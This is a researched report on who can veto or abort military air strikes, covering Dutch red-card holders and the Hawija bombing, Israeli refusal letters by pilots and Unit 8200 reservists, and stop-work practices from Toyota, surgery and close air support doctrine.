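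The holder checked each proposed attack against the law of war and the stricter Dutch rules of engagement, which allowed no expected civilian deaths. If the coalition expected damage only to buildings, the holder could approve the attack alone. If it expected civilian casualties, the holder had to refuse or consult the detachment commander, who could take the question to The Hague. The holder also had to ask higher up when unsure whether an attack fitted the rules. Britain had a similar arrangement in the same center, where Flight Lieutenant Modu, one of three Royal Air Force lawyers, advised the commanders who held delegated British authority.

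Planners sometimes asked the Dutch veto holder about a target early, and the holder could decline then. The formal decision came after analysts had developed the target and estimated the likely damage. Each country then had to declare whether it would carry out the attack. The Dutch holder had to wait until this stage for a limited look at Five Eyes intelligence, which the United States shares with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The holder could also ask for a change, such as a different hour, and accept the revised attack.

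After a refusal, the headquarters can offer the target to another member or send American aircraft. One Dutch red card holder told the commission about a proposed attack on a chlorine plant that might have caused civilian casualties. After talks with The Hague, the Netherlands declined. The refusal made people near the plant safer only if every other country with suitable aircraft also declined, or if it led the planners to reconsider.

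### Kosovo, Iraq and Libya

In NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo, allies could hold up targets for the whole alliance, a stronger power than a red card. They argued at length over whether to bomb Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 report from RUSI, a London defense institute. President Jacques Chirac of France later claimed credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, complained to the US Senate that an ally flying few of the missions could restrict the pilots who flew most of them.

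The United States could also bypass its allies. Its stealth aircraft, including B-2s, the type of bomber that hit the Chinese embassy, flew on separate American orders. The French defense ministry later objected that the Americans had run part of the war outside NATO's procedures.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Britain and Australia flew strike missions alongside the United States. British officials have said they were in constant dialogue with coalition partners and told them when a target was unacceptable or needed a different kind of attack. They said Britain aborted its part in an operation if it was illegal. Australian newspapers reported in 2004 that the country's Hornet pilots had broken off about 40 bombing runs because what they found at the target didn't match their briefing. The crews made those decisions in the cockpit, using observations unavailable to a red-card holder at headquarters.

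The most important refusals over Libya in 2011 came before the bombing began. Only eight of NATO's 28 members flew strike missions, and the Netherlands sent F-16s but did not let them attack ground targets. NATO counted about 9,700 strike sorties in seven months but published no count of red cards. A government that refuses to take part in any strikes doesn't have to examine individual targets, but it has little say over what its allies bomb.

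### Refusals against Islamic State

Dutch F-16s flew about 3,000 missions against Islamic State and used weapons more than 2,100 times, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). The commission found no sign that a Dutch holder ever used the red card during an attack, but it did find refusals during planning. In May 2015, for example, the Dutch turned down a mission after video showed civilians near the target.

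The Americans were also cautious at the time, so the small number of refusals doesn't necessarily mean that the veto holders approved almost anything. The Americans too had a limit of zero expected civilian deaths, which only higher authority could raise. The coalition's leaders cancelled several planned attacks because of the risk to civilians. In November 2015 a US Air Force official complained that, because of the limit, aircraft had returned from three quarters of bombing sorties with their weapons unused.

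Dutch staffing is a better reason for doubt. Until May 2015 a single holder in Qatar worked an average of 16 hours a day without a day off. The holders were all pilots, who knew more about weapons than about law or intelligence. The commission compared the Dutch team with Denmark's:

| Post at the operations center | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Red-card holder | From the start | December 2014 |
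| Lawyer | From the start | End of June 2015 |
| Intelligence officer | From the start | Mid-2016 |

Denmark is also outside the Five Eyes group. A Danish officer told the commission that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because its intelligence officer thought the evidence was too weak. Denmark could refuse to strike a building if the evidence that it was a military target was weak, and its intelligence officer did not have to prove that the building was harmless. By contrast, when the analyst doubted the Belgrade target in 1999, the officer in Naples reportedly asked him for a reason to cancel.

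### The bomb factory at Hawija

The target at Hawija was a pair of warehouses in an industrial zone where Islamic State built armored vehicles for suicide bombings. The coalition had been working on the target since December 2014. Two new Dutch red-card holders reached Qatar on May 11 and 18, 2015, so they had been there for about three weeks or less when Dutch F-16s attacked on the night of June 2.

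The Dutch veto holders knew that the warehouses in Hawija were a bomb factory and that the coalition expected no civilian deaths. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the Dutch approved the attack after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. The Dutch had the attack moved from 9 p.m. to midnight. But they had no lawyer or intelligence officer in the center to help them question what the Americans told them.

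The damage estimate left out explosives inside the building, which mattered a great deal for this target. The commission says that under the American method, staff map the area the exploding bomb could affect, look up how many people are likely to be there, and multiply by 1 for those close to the target or 0.25 for those farther out. With four people close and eight farther out, the estimate would be 4 + 2 = 6 casualties. If the tables show nobody there at midnight, the estimate is zero, and it stays zero even if explosives in the building triple the blast radius and the blast covers nine times the area.

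American doctrine leaves commanders to judge the effects of secondary explosions from their own knowledge and experience. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, said in a debate that it looked as if planners had kept calculating until the answer came to zero, although the effect of secondary explosions was practically impossible to estimate.

The explosives in the warehouses detonated, leveled the industrial zone and destroyed part of the neighboring residential district. The commission puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more, while *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*, by the Dutch peace organization PAX, puts it at 85 or more.

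The commission, led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager, delivered its report on January 27, 2025 (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). A year later, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) published an addendum that also summarizes the original conclusions. The commission blamed the deaths mainly on the intelligence services' failure to detect the large store of explosives. It concluded that the American commander had knowingly taken a risk, given his limited intelligence and the nearby homes, but gave great weight to the threat from the vehicle bombs. In its view, the Dutch reviewers had acted carefully by moving the attack to midnight, but the Netherlands had also knowingly taken a risk by leaving the center without a lawyer or intelligence officer, even though the Americans had said what staff they wanted there.

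The later hour may have helped less than the reviewers hoped. The commission found that both militaries should have known that people lived in the industrial zone as well as worked there, and that displaced people had increased their number. Striking later could avoid the workers, who go home before midnight, but not the residents asleep in the zone. The reviewers could also have asked how much explosive the factory contained, which required no access to secret files. If nobody knew, they had grounds to consult The Hague. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the newly arrived reviewers might reasonably have assumed that American analysts had considered the amount of explosive during six months of work.

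In written questions in 2020, members of the Dutch House of Representatives asked whether the CIA had warned of civilian casualties because of the nearby homes, and when the warning had reached the red-card holder. The holder could have used any such warning only if someone had passed it on.

### A warning in The Hague

According to the addendum, the Dutch military intelligence service objected to the whole Dutch arrangement in October 2014, seven months before Hawija. It told the chief of defense that Dutch officers at the coalition's headquarters could not see the data behind American intelligence and so, in its view, could not judge whether a target was lawful. That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar noted that he had to trust a damage estimate he was not allowed to see.

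The service set out five options, from no change to sending enough experts to help nominate and check targets. A stronger intelligence position would have required dozens of extra posts, several million euros and nine months to a year. But the government had already told parliament how many people it would send, and more intelligence staff for Iraq would have meant fewer for other missions. The commission never received the chief's reply. Even if he had agreed at once, most of the new staff would probably have arrived after Hawija, although one lawyer and one intelligence officer might have come sooner.

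The Dutch were also slow to learn from the attack. The detachment commander suspected civilian deaths as soon as he saw the video and told The Hague, but left this out of his official report. The Americans finished an investigation in September 2015 but did not give it to the Netherlands until January 2016. The Dutch public learned of its country's role only in 2019. The government apologized in March 2025 but still considers the attack lawful, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence. *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026), an internal inquiry into a Dutch strike on Mosul in 2016, recommends that future partners agree to tell the Netherlands immediately about any report of civilian casualties from a Dutch attack. Without such reports, a red-card holder can't know which estimates were wrong or how far to trust the next one.

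### Independent in rank, dependent for facts

The red card is powerful because its holder answers to another government. An American commander could neither order a Dutch holder to approve an attack nor write the holder's performance report. The rules also required a holder who had doubts to take them to a superior outside the American chain of command. If the holder said nothing, Dutch aircraft stayed out of the attack. At Minab, by contrast, the school stayed on the target list unless somebody acted on the warnings.

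This independence was of little use at Hawija, because the Dutch rules made the decision depend on an American estimate of civilian deaths. An estimate of one death would have required the holder to refuse or consult, but with an estimate of zero, the holder had to do so only if he or she suspected a problem. Dutch News reports that the commission found the pilots had no say, although the defense minister had told parliament that they could have aborted the mission.

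Countries that lend bases have a similar problem. *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by the British campaign group Drone Wars, examines American use of an air base in England. The British government's published legal position concerned defensive action against Iranian attacks in the region. But US Central Command coordinates all American operations against Iran under one plan. Britain can close the runway, but it is much harder to verify that a bomber using it serves only the purpose Britain approved.

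### When a partner's software nominates the target

When a partner's software nominates a target, the red card holder may have to trust that software as well as the partner's analysts. RUSI's report is not about the red card, but it describes how one ally's system may identify a strike as dangerous to civilians while another ally's unconnected system lists the site as a legitimate target. RUSI wants allies to align their targeting rules and connect their systems, which would let a Dutch warning about a school appear on an American screen. But if every ally relied on the same database, an outdated entry like the one for the school at Minab would mislead all of them, and the holder would have no second source to check it against.

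National vetoes are also harder to use when targets must be reviewed quickly. The Dutch used weapons about twice a day on average during their two deployments. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated center for air power, calls for a system that could handle more than ten times as many targets without extra human targeteers. If an ally's aircraft attacked 30 targets a day and one veto holder reviewed them all in a 16-hour shift, there would be 32 minutes for each. At 300 targets a day, there would be about three minutes for each, hardly enough time to consult the government in The Hague.

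RUSI expects that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, ministers would have to leave most decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders. It quotes a principle from Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to link sensors and weapons, that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI's researchers object that safeguards inherently slow a process. A red card delays an attack because someone has to consult another government first.

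Several practitioners told RUSI that strict safeguards are an unacceptable risk against enemies who ignore the rules. This argument is stronger for a missile launcher about to fire on allied troops than for a warehouse, and governments could write that difference into the red-card holder's instructions. For example, they could bar their aircraft from attacking any building on a machine-generated list unless a person had checked recent imagery of it. The holder could apply this rule in seconds, but only if the partner disclosed which targets came from software and how old the imagery was.

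## Refusal letters by Israeli pilots and intelligence reservists

Unlike red-card holders, Israeli pilots and intelligence analysts have no government-granted right to refuse a strike. In 2003 and 2014, however, groups of them announced in open letters that they would no longer do certain work against Palestinians. In 2025 nearly 1,000 current and former members of the air force called for an end to the war in Gaza, without refusing to serve. The army dismissed signatories each time. None of these letters is known to have stopped a particular attack, but a lieutenant acting alone stopped one in January 2003.

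### One lieutenant and a Fatah building

Early that month, two suicide bombers killed at least 22 people in Tel Aviv. The government told the army to list targets for retaliation, and planners chose a building used by Fatah, the Palestinian movement led by Yasser Arafat. The planners needed information from Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, and the job went to a junior officer whom the press called Lieutenant A.

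*Israeli officer tried for sabotaging raid* (McGreal, 2003) relays an account the lieutenant's colleagues gave the newspaper Ma'ariv. Intelligence officers usually helped find specific people whom the army wanted to attack, but this time his superiors named nobody. They asked him to identify the building and find out how many people were likely to be in it. He took this to mean that the army wanted to kill whoever happened to be there, so he withheld the information, and the army abandoned the raid. According to Israel National News, he eventually handed over the information, but too late for the air force to use it.

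The army spokesman's office confirmed the outline, acknowledging the removal of an intelligence officer who had disobeyed a direct order and impaired an operation, according to The Irish Times' *Israeli soldier foils attack on Palestinians*. Accounts differ on where the building was. Reports from 2003 place it in the West Bank, and McGreal specifies Nablus. Two later accounts place it in Gaza. One is from Ronen Bergman, who wrote a history of Israel's assassinations, in an interview with the journalist Kim Zetter, *The Israeli Intelligence Community’s Long History of Targeted Killings*. The other is in *Intel troops* by the journalist Elior Levy, who spoke to six of the Unit 8200 members behind the 2014 letter.

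More importantly, the accounts differ on the order itself. Levy's intelligence sources said the lieutenant was supposed to report when people were in the building, no matter who they were, so that the strike could go ahead. The army's inquiry, as Unit 8200 later taught it to trainees, found that he was supposed to make sure the building was empty. He was right to treat the order as clearly unlawful if the first version is true, whereas under the second he blocked an attack on an empty building. A request to count the people inside fits either version. But the senior officers McGreal cites in 2003 argued that the lieutenant should have gone to a superior, and that intelligence officers do not decide what is legal. If the plan had been to spare everyone in the building, they could more simply have said so.

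His unit commander tried him, rejected his plea that the order was illegal, and moved him to administrative work. Bergman instead writes that the military expelled him but dropped plans for a court-martial because it would have attracted too much attention. The two accounts may describe different stages of the case. McGreal attributes the light sentence, for an offense that would usually send a soldier to jail, to the many junior officers who took the lieutenant's side.

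Bergman explains that the F-16 pilot needed confirmation from intelligence before firing and never received it, so the lieutenant's refusal stopped the attack. The refusal also worked because nobody replaced him in time. With another day, a superior could have given the job to a different analyst, and the published accounts do not establish whether the air force hit the building later.

Bergman describes a similar case from 1982, when Defense Minister Ariel Sharon wanted to shoot down an airliner carrying Arafat. Air force commanders jammed communications and used other tricks until the operation was impossible. They were far senior to the lieutenant, but they too controlled something the attack required.

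By 2003 Sharon was prime minister, and according to Bergman he feared that other soldiers would copy the lieutenant. Unit 8200 added a lesson on the affair to all its courses. Instructors led trainees to conclude that an intelligence unit can't receive a manifestly unlawful order, because its members are not in the field and do not fire the weapons.

### The pilots' letter of 2003

In July 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, the leader of Hamas's military wing. The bomb killed Shehadeh, an assistant and 14 civilians, nine of them children, according to CBS News' *Some Israeli Pilots Refuse Strikes*. Major General Dan Halutz, who commanded the air force, said afterwards that his pilots could sleep well at night. McGreal (2003), in *Israeli pilots' revolt ruffles feathers*, quotes a captain, Alon R, who could not sleep well. He and his colleagues refused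 to see the bombing as an innocent mistake, because they believed anyone who chose a one-ton bomb for a crowded neighborhood knew what it would do.

On September 24, 2003, 27 current and former pilots and aircrew published a letter refusing to take part in attacks on "civilian population centers". They called such attacks illegal and immoral, blamed them on the occupation of Palestinian territory, and promised to keep flying every mission in defense of Israel. Scoop's *Israeli Air Force Pilots Refuse to Attack* carries an English translation. More than 30 people had endorsed the letter by December, though four had withdrawn.

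The best-known signatory was Brigadier General Yiftah Spector, who had helped bomb Iraq's nuclear reactor and still trained pilots. Halutz grounded nine signatories on active duty and several flight instructors. The direct effect on operations was small, because attack helicopters carried out almost all the targeted killings and only two of their pilots signed.

Signatories said that dozens of other pilots already avoided these missions through quiet arrangements with their squadron commanders, a practice Israelis call "gray refusal". These arrangements protect the pilot from trial and the commander from scandal, but another pilot still flies the mission, and officers above the commander may never learn why the first pilot refused.

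The newspaper Yediot Ahronot reported that dozens of helicopter pilots had met their wing commander to express concerns, and that some complained of bad intelligence that could endanger civilians. They were still flying most of the strikes, so their complaint was potentially more useful to a commander than a retired officer's signature on a refusal letter.

### The Unit 8200 letter of 2014

On September 12, 2014, weeks after a 50-day war in Gaza, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and military leaders a letter refusing to take part in actions against Palestinians. They were still willing to work against Israel's other adversaries. Ten of the 43 were officers, and the most senior was a major, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014).

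The letter, reproduced in the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014), mainly concerns surveillance. The signatories objected that the unit collected information on Palestinians whether or not they were involved in violence, and that Israel used this information to recruit collaborators. They told Levy that trainees learned to note a target's debts, illnesses and sexual orientation as possible means of extortion.

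Their objections to targeting appear mostly in the interviews. A translator called N. described watching a screen as a missile hit a suspect near a weapons store in Gaza. When the smoke cleared, the staff saw that they had killed a child. N. never learned whether anyone investigated. In the 2008 war, N. also objected to the bombing of a police parade, which killed 89 policemen, because N. thought it was immoral and took up hours in which the air force could have attacked rocket stores. An officer agreed to pass the objection up the chain of command, but N. got no answer.

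Critics argued that every intelligence service exploits human weakness, and asked why the signatories objected to blackmail only when Israel used it on Palestinians. The Forward's *Behind the Uproar Over Israeli Reservists Who Refuse To Spy on Palestinians* summarizes the signatories' reply that spying on a hostile army is different from spying on civilians whom one's own country rules. *IDF Dismisses Unit 8200 Reservists Who Refused To Serve in Palestinian Territories* (Lappin, 2015) reports that the army dismissed all 43 signatories the following January.

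### Protest without refusal in 2025

About 950 current and former air force reservists signed an advertisement that several Israeli newspapers carried on April 10, 2025. They demanded the return of the hostages held in Gaza, even if that meant stopping the war at once. They wrote that the fighting mainly served "political and personal interests" and warned that the fighting would kill hostages, soldiers and innocent civilians. In *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed*, Zitun and Ganot quote one signatory who stressed that the letter was "not a call to refusal". The army found that only about 10 percent of the signatories were active reservists, which would be fewer than 100 people.

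Before the letter appeared, brigadier generals phoned signatories on orders from the air force chief, Tomer Bar, to ask them to withdraw, and Bar warned reservists in person that he would dismiss anyone who signed, according to Transcend Media Service's *nearly 1,000 Israeli Air Force Reservists Demand End of Gaza War*. The army then announced that it would remove the active reservists who had signed.

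The dismissals seem to have spread the protest. Thousands of reservists and veterans, including members of Unit 8200, signed further petitions. Netanyahu called the signatories "an anarchistic group of pensioners" (Dayan, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025, *Thousands of Israeli reservists & veterans back Air Force letter*). Army sources told The Jewish Independent that the dismissals had backfired and that the army had acted under indirect pressure from the government.

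| Letter | What the signatories refused to do | Objection to targeting | Objection to a wider policy or war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, 2003 | Attack populated Palestinian areas | Central: strikes kill civilians | The occupation |
| Unit 8200, 2014 | Reserve duty directed at Palestinians | Secondary, and mostly in interviews | Central: surveillance and military rule |
| Air force, 2025 | Nothing | A brief warning about civilian deaths | Central: the war no longer serves Israel's security |

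Commanders could have met the main demand of 2003 by changing how the air force attacks, for instance by using smaller bombs or banning strikes in crowded streets, but only the government could meet the main demand of 2025.

### Did targeting change?

Israel became more careful in some strikes after the Shehadeh bombing, but this change began before the pilots wrote their letter. The New York Sun's *Israel Faces ‘Tragic Dilemma’ Over Targeted Killing* describes how Major General Amos Yadlin "woke up horrified" one morning in 2002 to learn that an operation, probably the Shehadeh strike, had killed 15 civilians. That afternoon he called a philosophy professor, Asa Kasher, and they began to write ethical guidelines. They also asked a mathematician for a formula to determine how many civilian casualties were acceptable.

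On September 6, 2003, eighteen days before the pilots' letter, eight Hamas leaders met for lunch in a house in Gaza. Avi Dichter, the head of the security service Shin Bet, wanted an all-out attack. The chief of staff, Moshe Yaalon, worried about the civilians nearby. The air force used a quarter-ton bomb, a quarter of the weight it had dropped on Shehadeh's home. The bomb destroyed only the third floor. The Hamas leaders on the ground floor survived, as did the host's wife and four children on the second. Yaalon said three years later that he still did not know whether he had been right.

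No documented change in targeting rules followed from the letter. Halutz met groups of pilots to tell them that targeted killings were not a war crime. In October 2003, missiles aimed at a car in a Gaza refugee camp killed 14 civilians. The available counts show no lasting improvement. Palestinian medical officials counted about 140 militants and more than 100 bystanders killed in the three years before the letter. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem counted 18 fighters and 15 civilians killed in roughly the first eight months of 2006. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is only rough.

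The pilots had more influence on public debate. Israelis revered them and could not easily dismiss them as pacifists, and by December they had received more than 500 letters of support. The signatories of 2014 and 2025 also got wide attention, but no published evidence connects either letter to a new rule on strikes.

### Politics and the internal route

The army objects that collective refusal turns a military unit into a political body. Halutz called the pilots' letter "political refusal" and asked how anyone could refuse an order that nobody had yet given. In 2025, an army official told the Associated Press that reservists could not exploit their military status while taking part in the fighting. According to LaPresse (2025), the official called doing so an abuse of the trust between commanders and subordinates.

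The argument against refusal is stronger for some objections than others. If pilots may withhold their service to change policy on the occupation, soldiers with the opposite politics may do the same when a government orders them to evacuate a settlement. Elected ministers would then have to bargain with whichever units they needed most. But a pilot who won't bomb a crowded street is objecting to something he would have to do himself. The 2003 signatories weakened their case by combining the two kinds of objection, although one captain told McGreal that they could not separate the bombing from the occupation. Lieutenant Colonel Avner Raanan thought the army applied its rule selectively, because Halutz had defended the settlements in uniform at a party convention.

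Soldiers normally judge particular orders, as Halutz rightly said, but pilots often know too little to do that. N. pointed out that commanders excused pilots because the pilots did not see the full intelligence, and excused Unit 8200 because it only passed information on. If both groups accept this, neither the intelligence soldier who knows who is in the building nor the pilot who bombs it feels entitled to object.

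Isaac Herzog, the leader of the opposition Labor Party and a former major in Unit 8200, responded to the 2014 letter by saying that there were other ways to complain. The unit had a "personal duty to report", which required soldiers to voice concerns that troubled them. One signatory thought this duty sometimes mainly protected superiors from blame. According to The Jerusalem Post, the unit's commander defended internal reporting by citing an officer who had reported a moral dilemma and received help. That example shows that reporting could help a troubled officer, but not that it could change an operation. N.'s unanswered complaint is also a single case, and nobody has published figures on how many complaints soldiers made or what happened to them. Military intelligence also had a devil's advocate office, but it reviewed assessments, not soldiers' moral objections.

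### Who can afford to refuse

The pilots wrote 14 months after the Shehadeh bombing, and N. signed almost six years after the police parade. Part of the delay was personal. One signatory, D., began to see the work differently only after leaving the army and watching *The Lives of Others*, a film about the East German secret police. Organizing also took time. The Unit 8200 group spent about a year on its letter, approaching people face to face and hinting at the subject until it seemed safe to discuss. A collective refusal that takes this long to prepare cannot prevent a mistaken strike on the day. Some people who agreed with the letter would not sign it, including a friend of N.'s who supported every word but feared for a planned career.

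Reservists can refuse more easily because they have already left full-time service. Before the letter, one reservist avoided call-ups by citing an exam or a trip abroad. Conscripts can't do that, and their commanders control their daily lives and can send them to jail. Career officers risk losing their income and the position they have worked for. In 1982 Colonel Eli Geva, then the youngest colonel in the army, refused to lead his brigade into Beirut and lost his command.

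Reservists who refuse can lose their civilian jobs or go to jail, however. One of the four who withdrew from the pilots' letter flew for the airline El Al, which had threatened to fire him, and another had lost his civilian job. Dozens of reservists from the ground forces went to jail around that time for refusing to serve in the occupied territories.

Reservists have some bargaining power. The German broadcaster DW notes that Israel's standing army is small and depends on a much larger reserve in wartime. But their power depends on how many refuse. Suppose an air force needs 20 crews a day and has 60 available. It has to cancel missions only if more than 40 refuse. The nine pilots whom Halutz grounded were far too few to force cancellations. Their dismissal also removed people who might have questioned a target from the cockpit, and their replacements had seen that objecting could lead to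 dismissal.

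## Authority to stop: factory cords, surgical pauses and aborted strikes

The Israeli pilots who refused missions lost their posts, while a worker on a Toyota assembly line can halt production as an ordinary part of the job. Industry and surgery have developed several ways for people to stop work without a superior's consent. Armed forces allow this on firing ranges and during some air attacks, but usually not for analysts who study a target from another continent.

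### A cord, a right and a pause

A worker who notices a problem on Toyota's line pulls a rope called the andon cord, which sounds an alarm and lights a signboard showing a team leader where to go. The line keeps moving while the leader comes to help. If they fix the problem in time, another pull on the cord cancels the alarm and the line never stops. Otherwise, it stops at a fixed position, the end of one complete work cycle. Lean Blog (2026), a site about manufacturing methods, puts the time between the pull and the stop at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota delays the stop to give the leader time to solve the problem and to keep the workstations in step if the line stops. Toyota now describes a call button that does the same job, and adds that work does not resume until someone has solved the problem.

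Pulling the cord is therefore a challenge that stops the line unless someone deals with the problem in time. The school at Minab, by contrast, stayed on the target list. A machine sensor can also trip the same light, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches Toyota's methods. Similarly, an automatic warning that a target's imagery was ten years old could put the target on hold until an analyst had looked at a new image.

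Stop-work authority, common on oil rigs and building sites, lets any worker, however junior, halt a job that looks unsafe, including someone else's. A supervisor then investigates, removes the hazard if there is one, and restarts the work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* advises employers to thank the person who stopped the work.

Both arrangements require someone to notice a problem and act on it, whereas a surgical team takes a time-out before every operation, whether or not anyone has a doubt. The time-out is part of a 19-item checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008, with pauses before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. During the second pause, the time-out, the team confirms that it has the correct patient, operation and side of the body. A nurse who suspects that the surgeon is about to open the wrong knee can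 say so then without having to interrupt.

### Does the surgical pause save lives?

The first large study of the checklist, published in 2009, compared patients at eight hospitals before and after its introduction. Deaths fell by 47 percent and complications by 36 percent, according to *Surgical checklists*, a 2013 paper on problems with its use. In a 2014 study of hospitals in Ontario, Canada, deaths fell by only 8.5 percent, which was not statistically significant, according to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* (2022).

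In before-and-after studies, improvements that would have happened anyway can look like effects of a checklist. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) partly dealt with this problem in a study of admissions to every acute hospital in Scotland from 2000 to 2014. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) reports that they linked the checklist to a 36.6 percent relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, and other parts of the program may have contributed to the fall.

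Ontario's hospitals may have had less room to improve. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a 2016 study from Chile, suggests that the checklist may reveal which institutions have not reached a high standard. Although the Chilean hospital was good by national standards, its patients had almost 30 percent lower odds of dying after it introduced the checklist.

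Some teams may also fill in the form without really pausing. Tartaglia and Matos (2022), in *Surgical safety checklist*, argue that the checklist, like any tool, is less beneficial when poorly implemented. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* (2022), a national survey in Ethiopia, fits their argument. Of the 135 facilities that used the checklist, 23 (17 percent) recorded deaths around the time of surgery, compared with 13 of the 30 that did not use it (43 percent). But a well-run hospital is probably more likely both to use a checklist and to keep its patients alive, so the survey can't show how much the pause itself contributed.

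Staff also skip the pause when they are in a hurry. At a neurosurgical center in Nepal, they did the time-out in only 67 percent of emergency operations and marked the incision site in 20 percent, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026). A strike cell chasing a moving vehicle would be under similar pressure. If it adopted a time-out, its commander would need to know how often the staff actually stopped, since a completed form would not show that.

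### Do workers use the power they have?

Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it about twice a week. The report attributed the difference to "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers", as Lean Blog (2007) quotes it. Ford had worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had trained team leaders to respond to the cord. Its workers had nearly everything Toyota's had, but they had no reason to believe that pulling the cord was safe. Ford's line may have had fewer problems, but almost certainly not a thousand times fewer. The low count was probably a bad sign, as it was in the hospital units that recorded few medication errors.

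Workers with formal stop-work authority hesitate for similar reasons. An article from SHRM, an American association of human resources managers, lists being new to the crew, feeling intimidated, and hearing from colleagues that "this is how we've always done it". Safety+Health mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) drew on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied gas industry and concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on its circumstances as well as their willingness.

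For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), the lead author spent three months at an Australian water company and rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work. Plumbers who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people. They called the dispatcher and described what the job needed. Nobody asked them to justify the decision, and they didn't think of it as a matter of safety.

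Written rules had much less effect. Crews had to complete checklists before hazardous work, and five of the six crews thought at least one item was impossible to satisfy. They carried on anyway because the next crew would have faced the same item with the same tools. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop only one job, a repair beside a railway line. The rule required a rail observer, and the company could send one.

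Havinga and colleagues counted any unfinished job as a decision to stop, including jobs that would have run past the end of a shift, so their figures don't show how often workers halt dangerous work. Their explanation is still useful for targeting. An analyst has a good reason to stop a strike if someone with a better camera or knowledge of the town can then examine the target. If the target will only come back an hour later with the same imagery, stopping achieves little, and the analyst will soon give up.

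They also warn that a stop-work policy can be used to blame workers after an accident, on the grounds that they had the authority to stop and should have used it. An analyst given the authority to stop a strike but no working line to the aircraft could be blamed in the same way.

### Ceasefires and aborts

Armed forces give stop authority to everyone on a firing range. Under West Point MWR's *Tronsrue Indoor Shooting Range Safety Brief*, anyone at the US military academy's range who sees an unsafe act can call "cease-fire". Shooters must then take their fingers off the trigger, put their weapons on safe and wait for instructions. The caller doesn't have to prove anything first. Stopping has almost no downside on a range, where the targets don't escape or shoot back. The rules are looser in combat, where the U.S. Marine Corps' *AR 385–63/MCO 3570.1D* (2025), a range safety regulation it shares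 with the Army, is only advisory for deployed units.

Close air support, meaning air attacks near friendly troops, has a check much like the surgical time-out. The 2014 edition of *JP 3-09.3*, the US doctrine for these attacks, sets out the procedure, though the Pentagon has since revised it. A controller, usually on the ground, describes the target, and the crew reads back its location and elevation. The two then confirm that they mean the same object. The doctrine advises controllers to ask questions with distinctive answers, such as which side of a building's courtyard opens onto the street. This is a better test than the last exchange over Kunduz, which left the building unconfirmed.

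When the aircraft begins its final run, everyone else stays off the radio until the controller clears or aborts the attack, except that the doctrine says "anyone can and should call an abort at any time they deem necessary". The standard call is the word "abort", spoken three times. If the enemy may be listening, the crew and the controller agree on a code beforehand so that nobody can fake the call. The caller needs no particular rank and doesn't have to give a reason, whereas the two-challenge rule lets a copilot take over only after the captain has failed to respond.

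The procedure mainly protects the attacker's own side. The controller must abort if the aircraft is lined up on the wrong target or if the attack seems to endanger friendly troops or the aircrew. Under the doctrine, controllers should also watch for civilians entering the area, but the arrival of civilians is not among the listed cases that require an abort.

An abort also has to come while the weapon can still be held or redirected. According to *JP 3-09.3*, a bomb that steers only by GPS may not be redirected after release, and an aircraft at medium altitude may release its weapon more than four nautical miles from the target. In the doctrine's examples, a laser-guided bomb falls for 24 seconds and a Hellfire missile flies for 14. For some weapons, the crew and the controller can agree in advance on where to steer the weapon if they decide to abort during that time.

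Australian pilots reportedly broke off about 40 attacks over Iraq in 2003. They could see that the targets didn't match their briefings, and they controlled the weapons. At Kunduz, by contrast, the first people to report that the gunship was hitting a hospital had no direct contact with the aircraft, and the attack continued for another 19 minutes.

### Who cannot call an abort

In practice, "anyone" means anyone on the radio frequency for the attack. That includes the aircrew, the controller and observers on the ground, but not most of a targeting cell. The specialist who estimated civilian harm, or the person who keeps the no-strike list, may not know that the attack has begun.

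Remote analysts are the most important omission, because they may have the best view. According to the doctrine, people who gather intelligence for these attacks normally report through intelligence channels. Even if someone had told the screeners at Uruzgan they could call an abort, the helicopter crews would not have heard the call, because the screeners could communicate only through a chat room.

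If every analyst were on the frequency, several people might talk at once in the last seconds of an attack, and an analyst who had missed the previous ten minutes might stop a strike that was saving lives. But a single word is less disruptive than a discussion, and the doctrine already accepts that risk from everyone else on the frequency. A cell could also give the power to stop a strike to one senior analyst, who would listen to the radio and read the chat.

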